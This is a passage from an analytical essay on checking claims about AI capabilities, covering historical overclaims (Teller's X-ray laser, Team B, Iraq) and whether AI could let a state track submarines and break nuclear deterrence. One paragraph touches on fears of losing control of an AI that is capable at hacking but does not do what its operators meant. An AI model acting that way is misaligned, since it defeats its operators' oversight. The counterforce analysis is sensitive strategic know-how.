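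Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies but wants the claims about the future examined first. He calls the result "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics of the kind that tells people what to do. A security analyst could use the same distinction. A scenario in which AI blacks out cities may be a good way to explore how a country depends on its power grid, but it is no basis for ordering every power company to disconnect from the internet.

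Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, also defends thinking about the future, as long as people investigate the "ifs" themselves. He warns that someone who fixes on a single plausible future stops looking for others, even when the prediction is well founded. For example, a navy convinced that AI will let satellites find its submarines may neglect a threat from underwater drones.

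Only part of Nordmann's argument holds if the technology arrives in three years instead of thirty. The logical point still stands, because a conditional never establishes that its "if" clause is true. Attention is still scarce, and probably scarcer, since there are more candidate technologies to consider at once. But the assumption that the imagined technology is remote fails, and so does the contrast between speculative and present problems that depends on it. A problem that is speculative when a government commissions a report may be present by the time the government receives it.

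Waiting also becomes riskier. Nordmann praises ethicists who waited patiently for a genuine nanotechnological problem and eventually got one in the toxicity of nanoparticles. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) describes David Collingridge's dilemma, which underlies such choices. People at first know too little about a technology's consequences to steer it well, but by the time they know more, it is too entrenched for them to change much. De Jong advises matching the method to the technology's maturity, by examining the promises and the people who make them while the technology is immature, and its likely effects as it develops. If it matures within a couple of years, though, there may be almost no time between the two stages, and ethicists would have to do both at once.

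Machine intelligence is the example in Nordmann's paper that now looks most mistaken. He called it "incredible" less than twenty years before AI systems were writing software and answering questions for people all over the world. His objection to Bostrom's inference was sound, but it led him to dismiss a technology he should have taken seriously. Analysts will repeat this error if they require evidence from people who predict a capability but not from people who call it remote.

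Versions of the scarcity argument are common in debates about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with AI's existential risk, who has questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve. It also mentions Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions about what AI will be able to do. Meta would have had to comply with any rules that governments wrote for more powerful models, so self-interest could have motivated Clegg's skepticism, just as it can motivate boasts about AI.

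### Products that did not work

Nordmann was worried about ethical debates over technologies that nobody had built. People also debate the ethics of products that companies already sell but that don't work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers routinely skip the question of whether an AI system functions at all. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market.

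"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the term "functionality assumption" for the mistake of taking for granted that AI works, and finds it in both critics and sellers of AI. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly use the four-fifths rule to check whether the software selects enough applicants from protected groups. They rarely check whether it picks good employees, so software that tossed a coin for each applicant would generally pass the audit.

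Raji and colleagues borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel for criticism that feeds on a company's own exaggerations. The product sold by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores, though many people feared the firm could use these profiles to manipulate voters. Debating a technology's dangers makes it look powerful, and Nordmann and Rip had noticed something similar in nanotechnology, where the most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate.

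For evidence, Raji and colleagues went through a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or driven by data and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The available data do not contain the answer, or no such answer exists | Software that infers "criminality" from a face |
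| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, an adversary interferes, or people use the system in ways nobody planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
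| Communication failures | Sellers invent or exaggerate what the system can do | ScaleFactor's accounting "AI", much of whose work accountants did by hand |

In one case, the British government acted on a capability it had not checked. After journalists exposed cheating on English tests for foreign students, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else. It labeled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid" and another 39% "questionable". The Home Office, which controls visas, could not validate these results itself, and it began canceling visas without first asking an outside expert. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those figures describe the share of "invalid" labels that were wrong, ETS mislabeled between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

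This evidence is of limited use for judging the models of 2026. The cases stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, and many involve narrow systems that score or flag people using poor data. Raji and colleagues also chose the cases because the technology had failed, so the collection can show how AI products fail but not how often. It is even weaker evidence of what the best current models can do. In one case, a language model in Google's search engine overlooked a negation and presented a list of things *not* to do during a seizure as advice. We can infer little from that error about a model trained five years later.

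Some of the failures don't depend on how good the model is. Police records show where the police looked for crime, and a more intelligent model cannot recover crimes that nobody recorded. Salespeople can exaggerate what even a good model can do. A company can also build a product around an excellent model without testing whether the product does its job, so someone buying AI for a hospital in 2026 should still ask to see it work there.

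Raji and colleagues go further and call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". They argue that such fears rest on the assumption that the industry can already get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that choosing the objective is the only hard part. Their judgment was about the technology of 2022, and anyone relying on it now has to make the case again with current models. The reasoning was also doubtful at the time, because a system can be very good at breaking into computers and bad at doing what its operators meant. People who worry about control fear this combination most, so they are not reassured that developers have trouble making AI follow instructions.

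### What stood in for evidence in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. More of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry than from any other group. Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses kept invoking and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach argues that these shared beliefs served "as a proxy" for evidence.

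Senators tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated witnesses' claims. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed "curing cancer" and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

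The pattern is less uniform than Leach suggests. Another of the examples, Senator Dick Durbin, spoke of AI's "potential" and said that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. Some of the large claims also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that AI matching human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, if anyone succeeded in building it. By Leach's calculation, that is 222 times the value of the American stock market. Russell did not explain in the hearing how he got the figure.

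Leach also finds a contradiction in the testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable when they argued against limits on it, and as fragile when they warned that regulation would hold back innovation. Both claims could be true, since a law might slow American companies without stopping AI worldwide. But a senator would need evidence about whom a given law would slow and by how much. The slogans about genies and bottles that a witness and a senator both used do not provide that evidence.

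In the study, Leach reasonably criticizes the senators for accepting unproven capabilities, but then endorses the view that the technology "will never live up to this (AI) hype". That is also a prediction about capability, and Leach defends it mainly by arguing that AI models copy patterns without understanding. A senator who wants to know whether a model can help find a drug would do better to check whether it has already done so than to ask whether it understands chemistry.

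### Teller's X-ray laser

The most expensive unchecked claims have usually been about weapons. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, promoted a laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space. In the instant before the explosion destroyed the device, rods around the bomb would turn part of its energy into X-ray beams and fire them at Soviet missiles. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Teller had helped to found, tested the idea in underground explosions in Nevada, and their instruments appeared to show a laser at work.

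In December 1983, Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later he told senior officials, including an arms control adviser, that a single desk-sized device might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its view.

Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, could check these claims, and he knew that his physicists were still trying to establish basic facts about the beam. He drafted letters to correct Teller's. The laboratory's director would not let him send them, and in 1985 Woodruff resigned from his post. Physicists at the rival laboratory in Los Alamos had meanwhile suggested that impurities in the measuring equipment might have made the beam look brighter than it was.

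The claims helped win political support and money for the laser, which became one of the best-known parts of Reagan's missile defense plan. Livermore kept testing it for years, but it never became a weapon, and the government had abandoned it by the early 1990s.

At best, the tests had *demonstrated* that a nuclear explosion could drive an X-ray laser. Teller wrote as if the laser would soon be *effective* against an enemy who could build faster missiles or attack the device first. His reputation and his laboratory's future were tied to the project, though he need not have been lying. Woodruff worked for the same laboratory and had much the same interest in its funding, so an official could not have decided which of them to believe by looking at who paid them. The official needed to hear from both men, but the laboratory let only Teller's letters out.

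### The Soviet detector that nobody had seen

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, allowed panels of outside experts to write assessments to compete with the government's own. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Among other things, it examined whether the Soviet Union could find American submarines without listening for them, for instance by detecting the disturbance they leave in the water. American intelligence knew of Soviet research on such methods but had not seen a system that threatened the fleet.

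Team B called the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand", given how much effort the Soviet Union was putting into the problem. It then suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems, treating the lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion.

A little probability theory shows what is wrong with this. Let π be the chance, before anybody looks, that the system exists, and let *s* be the chance that an existing system would stay hidden from American intelligence. If the system does not exist, there is nothing to see. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the system exists is

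π*s* / (π*s* + 1 − π)

If π is 30% and the Soviets have an even chance of hiding the system, an empty search lowers the probability to about 18%. If they can hide it perfectly, the probability stays at 30%. No value of *s* will raise it. Heavy Soviet spending on research was a fair reason to start with a high π, but the failure to find a system gave Team B no reason to go higher.

The US Navy was in the best position to check, because it knew where its submarines had been and could look for signs that Soviet forces had followed them. Team B's conclusions soon leaked to the press, and opponents of arms control used them to argue that the government had underestimated the Soviet Union. The submarine passage was a small part of the report, and any particular decision is hard to trace to it.

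No evidence ever emerged of a Soviet system that could locate America's missile submarines. Team B was partly right, because the Soviet Navy did fit some of its attack submarines with sensors for following another submarine's wake. But its reasoning was flawed, because its members would have reasoned the same way if the Soviets had built nothing.

### Iraq's weapons

American intelligence agencies stated in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Congress authorized the use of force later that month, and the United States led an invasion in March 2003. Investigators then searched Iraq and found no stockpiles.

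In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the estimate suffered from, among other faults, a "layering" effect, in which analysts based new judgments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes chemical agents. A colleague takes this as given and judges it 80% likely that the army is putting the agents into shells. A third takes that as given and thinks it 80% likely that the shells have reached the troops. The chance that all three are right is about 51%, but somebody who reads only the third analyst's work sees 80%. If the analysts write "we judge" instead of giving a number, the reader may not see any doubt.

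The case that Iraq had chemical weapons had a similar basis. Satellite photographs showed tanker trucks of a type that analysts associated with moving chemical munitions, and when more of these trucks appeared, analysts took it as a sign of growing activity. A presidential commission pointed out in 2005 that American satellites had also begun to photograph the sites more often, which would have shown more trucks even if the Iraqis had changed nothing.

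The analysts could have caught much of this themselves by tracing each judgment back to the photographs and agents' reports it came from. They also had an outside check from United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites over the next few months without finding any stockpiles. By then many officials were so confident that they took the empty sites as proof of how well Iraq hid its weapons, repeating Team B's mistake. Iraq had a long record of deceiving inspectors, so some suspicion was reasonable. That record justified giving less weight to the inspectors' failure to find weapons, but the officials wrongly treated the failure as evidence that Iraq had them.

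### Eighty percent of ransomware

The most recent of these cases is about AI and ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a 2025 working paper, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, examined some 2,800 ransomware attacks and attributed about 80% of them to groups that used AI. MIT Sloan publicized the figure, and others repeated it as the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI.

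That is a different claim. A gang might use a chatbot to correct the grammar in its ransom notes and otherwise work as it did in 2015. If researchers count every attack by a gang that uses AI for anything, they can reach 80% even if AI made no difference to any of the break-ins. A company deciding how to defend itself needs to know the *uplift*, which the figure did not measure.

In the autumn of 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont checked the paper, as any reader could have, and objected that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI. Some of the malware it discussed had not been active for years. MIT took the paper down soon afterward and said it was being revised.

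No law or large budget is publicly known to have depended on the number, so it probably did little harm compared with the other cases. It was used mainly in headlines and in arguments for buying AI-based defenses, and it suited both because it was precise, alarming, and attached to a famous university's name. Each person who repeated it could assume that someone earlier had checked its source.

The withdrawal leaves the real share unknown. Criminals do use AI, and better models may well make ransomware worse. A security chief who stopped treating AI as a threat because of the retraction would therefore also be assuming a share that nobody had measured.

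## How far can physics, mathematics and a list of requirements settle the matter?

Analysts can check some capability assumptions without testing an AI system. They can list everything the capability would require, work out what physics allows, and ask whether mathematics rules anything out. A good test case is whether AI could let a state destroy a rival's second-strike force, because all three methods apply and people have recently argued both sides in some detail.

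### What the attacker has to do

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must achieve at the same time. It must keep the rival from *launching on warning*, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. It must destroy the rival's submarines, its truck-mounted missiles and its missiles in hardened silos. It must stop whatever the rival still launches. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

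The taboo concerns willingness, not capability. Each of the other five requirements depends partly on inference (drawing conclusions from data), which AI might do much better than people, and partly on sensors, weapons and time.

| Requirement | What better inference could supply | What still takes sensors, weapons or time |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Picking faint traces out of noise and combining reports from many sensors | Sensors near enough to register a trace, frequent sightings, weapons within reach |
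| Mobile launchers | Searching images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts | Satellites overhead often enough, warheads that arrive before the truck moves |
| Silos | Very little, since their positions are known | Many accurate warheads |
| Launch on warning | Finding flaws in the software of warning and command networks | Access to those networks, missiles stationed close to the rival |
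| Surviving missiles | Predicting flight paths and telling warheads from decoys | Thousands of interceptors already in place |

Defeating launch on warning depends least on AI. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in about ten. He cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who thought that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to process a warning and respond. If so, an attacker with existing weapons could already hit those targets before Russia responded.

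But a submarine at sea doesn't have to win the race, because it can retaliate the next day. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack is most feasible in peacetime, when only a handful of submarines would be in unknown locations.

### Ten submarines

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker finds each one with probability *p*. If the detections are independent, the chance of finding all ten is *p*¹⁰.

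| Chance of finding each boat | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of finding at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

A searcher with a 90% chance of finding each boat would be extraordinarily good by today's standards, but would still miss at least one boat in the force about two times out of three.

But the calculation assumes that the attacker's chance of finding one boat is independent of whether it finds the others, which is rarely realistic. Suppose the attacker relies on one new sensor, which has a 90% chance of working against all the boats and otherwise works against none. The attacker still has a 90% chance of finding any given boat, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35% to 90%. The other 10% of the time, all ten escape. With independence, the chance of four or more escaping would be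 only about 1%.

Dependence can also hurt the attacker. If it has nine underwater drones, each able to follow one submarine indefinitely, and randomly chooses which nine of ten submarines to follow, each submarine has a 90% chance of being followed, but the attacker can never follow all ten at once. A 90% chance of finding each submarine is therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 90% of finding the whole force.

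A countermeasure can lower the chance of detection for every boat at once. Suppose a navy finds each of its rival's ten boats 99% of the time in peacetime and calculates a 90% chance of finding all ten. If there is a 30% chance that the rival is holding back a countermeasure that would cut the 99% to 50%, the real chance of finding all ten is about 63%. The navy might not learn of the countermeasure until the war began, since the rival has good reason to save it.

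Multiplying the requirements together needs the same care, because they partly substitute for each other. An attacker with good missile defenses can miss something and still succeed. How much the defenses can make up for depends on what the attacker misses. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. If misses are independent, stopping all 200 warheads with a probability above 90% would take ten shots at each, or 2,000 interceptors. This calculation leaves out decoys, which might fool all ten interceptors fired at a warhead in the same way.

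### Why hiding is easier than finding

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will soon make such an attack possible. Submarines are the hardest targets because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks nearly all radio and radar waves. Searchers must rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and mixes with the noise of ships. Submarines are also now so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

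An optimist would say that AI could detect submarines by combining many weak clues, such as sonar, small disturbances in the magnetic field, and radar images of the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Winter-Levy accepts that this is plausible in outline. But somebody would still have to put the sensors in the water, some of them where the rival could sabotage them, and most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves.

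A sighting also goes out of date quickly. An hour after a submarine is seen moving at 10 knots, it could be anywhere in an area of 314 square nautical miles, and after a day the area is about 180,000. An AI that had studied the captain's habits might narrow this down, but it couldn't predict a course chosen at random. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) similarly argues that an attacker has to track submarines and mobile launchers until the weapons arrive, and that this need for real-time information limits what machine learning can add.

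AI has better prospects against mobile launchers. American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so AI developers have plenty of pictures to train on. But a state can hide its launchers cheaply. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles and nets over roads. A state could also drive its launchers faster, at some risk of accidents. None of these measures requires the defender to have good AI.

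The main obstacle to missile defense is the scale of the hardware. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell decoys from warheads if it had reliable data on decoys, but rivals can withhold or falsify that data.

He thinks cyberattacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, so an attacker would need to disable many of them at once. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because doing so might look like the start of a war. Cutting off the leadership also may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been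 destroyed.

These are good reasons to doubt that the attack would work, but most depend on what the defender does. The Soviet Union was slow to respond when the US Navy became good at tracking its submarines between the 1960s and 1980s. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale says the Americans could track almost all of the missile submarines, while Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Even by Winter-Levy's account, submarines were less safe then than they are now. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, because it depends on whether one side gains an advantage faster than the other can adapt.

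### If research becomes cheap

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has protected second-strike forces. He expects AI to be able to do much of the intellectual work in military research by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford a large constellation of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, drones to follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States considered orbiting interceptors in the 1980s and dropped the idea partly because of the cost. A rival without comparable AI would face the same costs as before.

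Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21% or 22%, and production 31% to 51%. Pimpale suggests that AI could lower the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. But if AI made research, administration and sales free and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs.

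Some of that is possible. Production costs include engineers' salaries. A device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, which the manufacturer must recover from very few sales. But a state that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many units even without AI. The remaining costs would be mostly metal, fuel, factory work and launches. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't require progress in robotics, which is hard to accept for a project of that size.

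His example of missile defense requires even more. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defense loses the spending race. He then supposes a hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's cost, to $100,000, which reverses the result. A tenfold reduction would only make the two prices equal, and the defense would still lose if its interceptors missed almost half the time.

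The proposed sensors face limits that money can only partly remove. Pimpale suggests supplementing radar with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and could detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Suppose the water removes 3% of the light per meter, which is roughly right for clear ocean. A pulse that travels down 200 meters and back then loses all but about one part in 200,000 of its light. If the submarine dives another 100 meters, the returning light is more than 400 times weaker still. Better software might recover a signal a few times fainter, but the submarine can cancel that gain by going slightly deeper.

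Even so, Pimpale's argument is more worrying than one that relies on unknown inventions. Radar can detect submarine wakes under some conditions, and the American government already plans to launch the first satellite of a large radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed. He concedes that a defender can produce tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but expects the attacker to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can think of the next.

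The attacker would also have trouble hiding the preparations. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile defense, and would have time to react. They might not notice that the attacker had become better at interpreting data it already collected. Work that AI can do alone is therefore easier to keep secret than construction, unless the attacker can disguise what it builds. Pimpale imagines nuclear weapons hidden in what looks like a data center in space.

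### A detector for the Strait of Gibraltar

Physics can settle more when someone works out the numbers for a single method. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, did this for antineutrinos, particles emitted by every working nuclear reactor, including those in submarines. No shield would stop them and seawater doesn't weaken them, but they pass through detectors almost as easily, which makes them hard to detect.

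The detector would be a tank holding 20,000 metric tons of liquid. When an antineutrino hits a proton in the liquid, it produces two flashes of light about a ten-thousandth of a second apart. The pair of flashes helps distinguish antineutrinos from natural radioactivity. Most of the remaining false signals come from cosmic rays, so the tank has to sit deep in the sea, preferably at 300 meters or more.

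For a submarine with a top speed of 20 knots that passes in a straight line, the expected number of antineutrinos detected is about

0.31 × *P* × *M* × *s*² / *x*

Here *P* is the reactor's maximum power in units of 100 megawatts, *M* is the mass of the detector in thousands of tons, *s* is the submarine's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and *x* is its closest distance in kilometers.

Hallsjö treats the Strait of Gibraltar as a channel 6 kilometers wide and 500 meters deep, with the detector in the middle. A submarine that stays as far from the detector as possible passes at about 3 kilometers. With a 100-megawatt reactor and a speed of 18 knots, it produces about 1.6 detections on average during a six-hour passage, while the background produces about 0.11. If the operators raise the alarm after two detections, they catch the submarine 51% of the time and have a 0.55% chance of a false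 alarm in a six-hour period without a submarine. If they raise it after one, they catch 82% of submarines, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 10%. If they restart the count every six hours, they would have a false alarm about every six weeks with the two-detection threshold and every two or three days with the one-detection threshold.

AI could improve these figures only slightly. Even a perfect analyst, who never mistook a cosmic ray for an antineutrino, would miss one submarine in five, because with 1.6 detections expected there is a 20% chance of none. At 100 kilometers, the expected number falls to 0.05, and the analyst would miss 19 out of 20. Missing fewer would require more detectors, bigger ones, or a closer approach.

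More detectors are feasible in a strait. Hallsjö finds that a line of three would roughly halve the greatest distance at which a submarine could pass the nearest detector, and would make detection much more reliable. But the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom is about 800 kilometers wide, and matching the single Gibraltar detector's performance there would take about 133 detectors, holding almost 2.7 million tons of liquid in total. With 80 detectors, a submarine could pass as far as 5 kilometers from the nearest one, and the signal would be considerably weaker. Hallsjö concludes that a line of detectors could supplement sonar in narrow, deep straits but would be very expensive across wide ones.

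He calls his results upper limits for a submarine that doesn't try to evade the detector. His submarines travel in straight lines at constant speed, and he estimates the background with a simple formula instead of simulating a real detector. If a submarine slowed from 18 to 9 knots to evade detection, the signal would fall to a quarter by his formula, and the two-detection rule would catch the boat only about 9% of the time. A real submarine would gain less from slowing down, because its reactor also powers equipment unrelated to propulsion. The assumed width also favors the searcher, because the strait is about 14 kilometers across at its narrowest. If a submarine could use all of that, a single detector would catch it about a fifth of the time.

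Even a perfect fence would reveal only that a submarine had passed, not where it was a day later, and it would never detect a missile submarine that stayed on its own side. Hallsjö has shown that physics permits detection in a strait and that it might be worth an engineer's time. No detector of plausible size could search the open ocean this way. This leaves open whether some other method could.

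### Required and achieved performance

Physicists made a similar comparison for missile defense during the argument over President Reagan's program, in which Teller's X-ray laser was prominent. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society published a review of *directed-energy weapons*, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. For each type, the group compared the performance a weapon would need with what laboratories had achieved.

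All existing candidates needed to improve by a factor of at least 100 in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense. The group estimated that even under the best circumstances, just learning whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack would take a decade or more of intensive research.

The comparison was useful to officials who could not judge the physics themselves, because it replaced a dispute between experts with a number that later experiments could update. It did not show that the weapons were impossible. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so if performance doubled every two years, laboratories would close the gap in about 13 years. If AI made research ten times faster, as OpenAI's researchers imagined for undersea sensing, closing it would take only 16 months, not counting the time to build the weapon and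 put it in space. The comparison would still be valid, because the weapon would require the same power, but it would not guarantee many years of safety.

### What "NP-hard" means for a searcher

Some writers go further and argue that mathematics prevents AI from succeeding. ScienceBlog reports this argument from the RAND study that treated human brainpower as no longer a constraint: combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", so no amount of computing power can guarantee an answer in time to be useful.

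Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding it seems slow. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This open question is called P versus NP.

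Matching reports from different sensors shows how the difficulty arises. If two satellites each report the same ten ships, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the reports, but known algorithms find the best match without trying them all. Adding a third satellite raises the number to about 13 trillion, and finding the best match across three sets of reports is NP-hard in general.

Even so, a computer could handle ten ships. NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst cases as the problem gets larger. It doesn't imply that a particular case, a typical case, or a case of the size a navy faces will be difficult. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, yet lecture notes from MIT say that programs often solve it very efficiently in practice,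 though they still fail on some real cases.

A searcher may also need only a good answer. *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, a post on smu160's personal blog, calls the assignment of interceptors to warheads "fundamentally intractable" because finding the best assignment is NP-hard, but a defender doesn't need the best one. In 2007 Ravindra Ahuja and colleagues found nearly optimal assignments for 200 weapons and 400 targets within seconds. And if all interceptors are equally likely to hit a given warhead, assigning each interceptor in turn to the target where it most reduces the expected damage gives the best plan. Missile defense is difficult because interceptors miss, are expensive and cannot easily recognize decoys. The post also mentions cost, which is a much better argument than NP-hardness.

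One reply is that war isn't a typical case, because the rival chooses what the sensors see and will try to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that programs for combining sensor data have to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and that an opponent with AI could learn to exploit them. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't follow from NP-hardness, which means only that hard cases exist. The rival would have to know how to construct those cases using real submarines and decoys.

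Deception can work even where the computation is easy. Suppose a submarine is hiding among ten decoys that sound exactly like it. The data fit eleven locations equally well, so even a computer with unlimited power could only guess, and would be right one time in eleven. Geist and Blumenthal also warn that wrong assumptions lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions. These arguments are about missing or misleading information, so they would hold even if somebody discovered a fast method for every problem in NP. The decoy argument no longer applies, however, if even one sensor can distinguish the decoys from the submarine.

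### The hypothesis that fell

In October 2026, an OpenAI system overturned one of the assumptions behind many arguments about computational difficulty, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. More exactly, the claim was that for formulas built from clauses of three variables each, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number greater than zero. Adding a certain number of variables would therefore always double the work, however clever the method. The system found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that.

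*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not establish that P equals NP. An algorithm can take much less than exponential time and still not count as fast. For example, 2^√*n* grows more slowly than any exponential of the kind in the hypothesis, but for a problem with 10,000 variables it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while *n*³ is 10¹².

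The practical change is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven running time tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any problem that fits in a computer's memory, this version is therefore no faster than brute-force search.

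The refutation removes support for any argument that combining sensor data must take exponential time because of the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the data any easier to combine than they were in September. RAND's claim, as ScienceBlog reports it, relies on P differing from NP, which remains possible and unproved. We can't infer much from either the hypothesis or its refutation about whether a navy could find ten submarines.

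The episode does show a weakness in using unproved conjectures as limits on AI. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years, and an AI system refuted it. An analyst who imagines an AI far more capable than any person has to allow that it might refute other conjectures too.

### Which limits last

Limits on what the data contain are the most durable. Even a more intelligent AI can't detect a submarine from antineutrinos if none interact in the detector's tank, or tell a submarine from a decoy that matches it exactly. But each of these limits applies to only one method in one setting. Ruling out antineutrino detectors in the open ocean still leaves radar, sonar and drones that follow submarines. To rule out the capability altogether, somebody would have to rule out each of those too, along with methods nobody has thought of yet.

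Flight times and the speed at which a submarine can move away from where it was spotted will also change little. An attacker can get around these limits only by keeping sensors and weapons close to every target. Costs and performance gaps are less reliable limits, because AI-driven research would reduce them. It makes sense to treat them as estimates of how long a defender has, and to revise them when the pace of research changes. Countermeasures last only as long as the defender keeps improving them, which requires knowing the threats it faces. Worst-case hardness offers the least protection, even if P and NP turn out to differ.

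This suggests that better inference alone is unlikely to be enough to expose the second-strike force. Tracking every submarine at once would take a great deal of equipment that no state is known to have, and rivals would probably see some of it being built. Outsiders would find it hardest to rule out that a state already collects signals that reveal submarines but has not yet learned to interpret them. In that case, a new program could expose the submarines without any new equipment, and the navy that owned them might have no warning.

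## What can tests of an AI system establish?

Physics can show that a sensor will never register a submarine, but finding out whether an AI system can interpret what a sensor does register, or break into a network, requires testing it on the task. Navies do not publish such tests. Far more is public about AI's abilities in cyber operations, largely because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since 2023 and published many of its results.

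### From a feared outcome to a score

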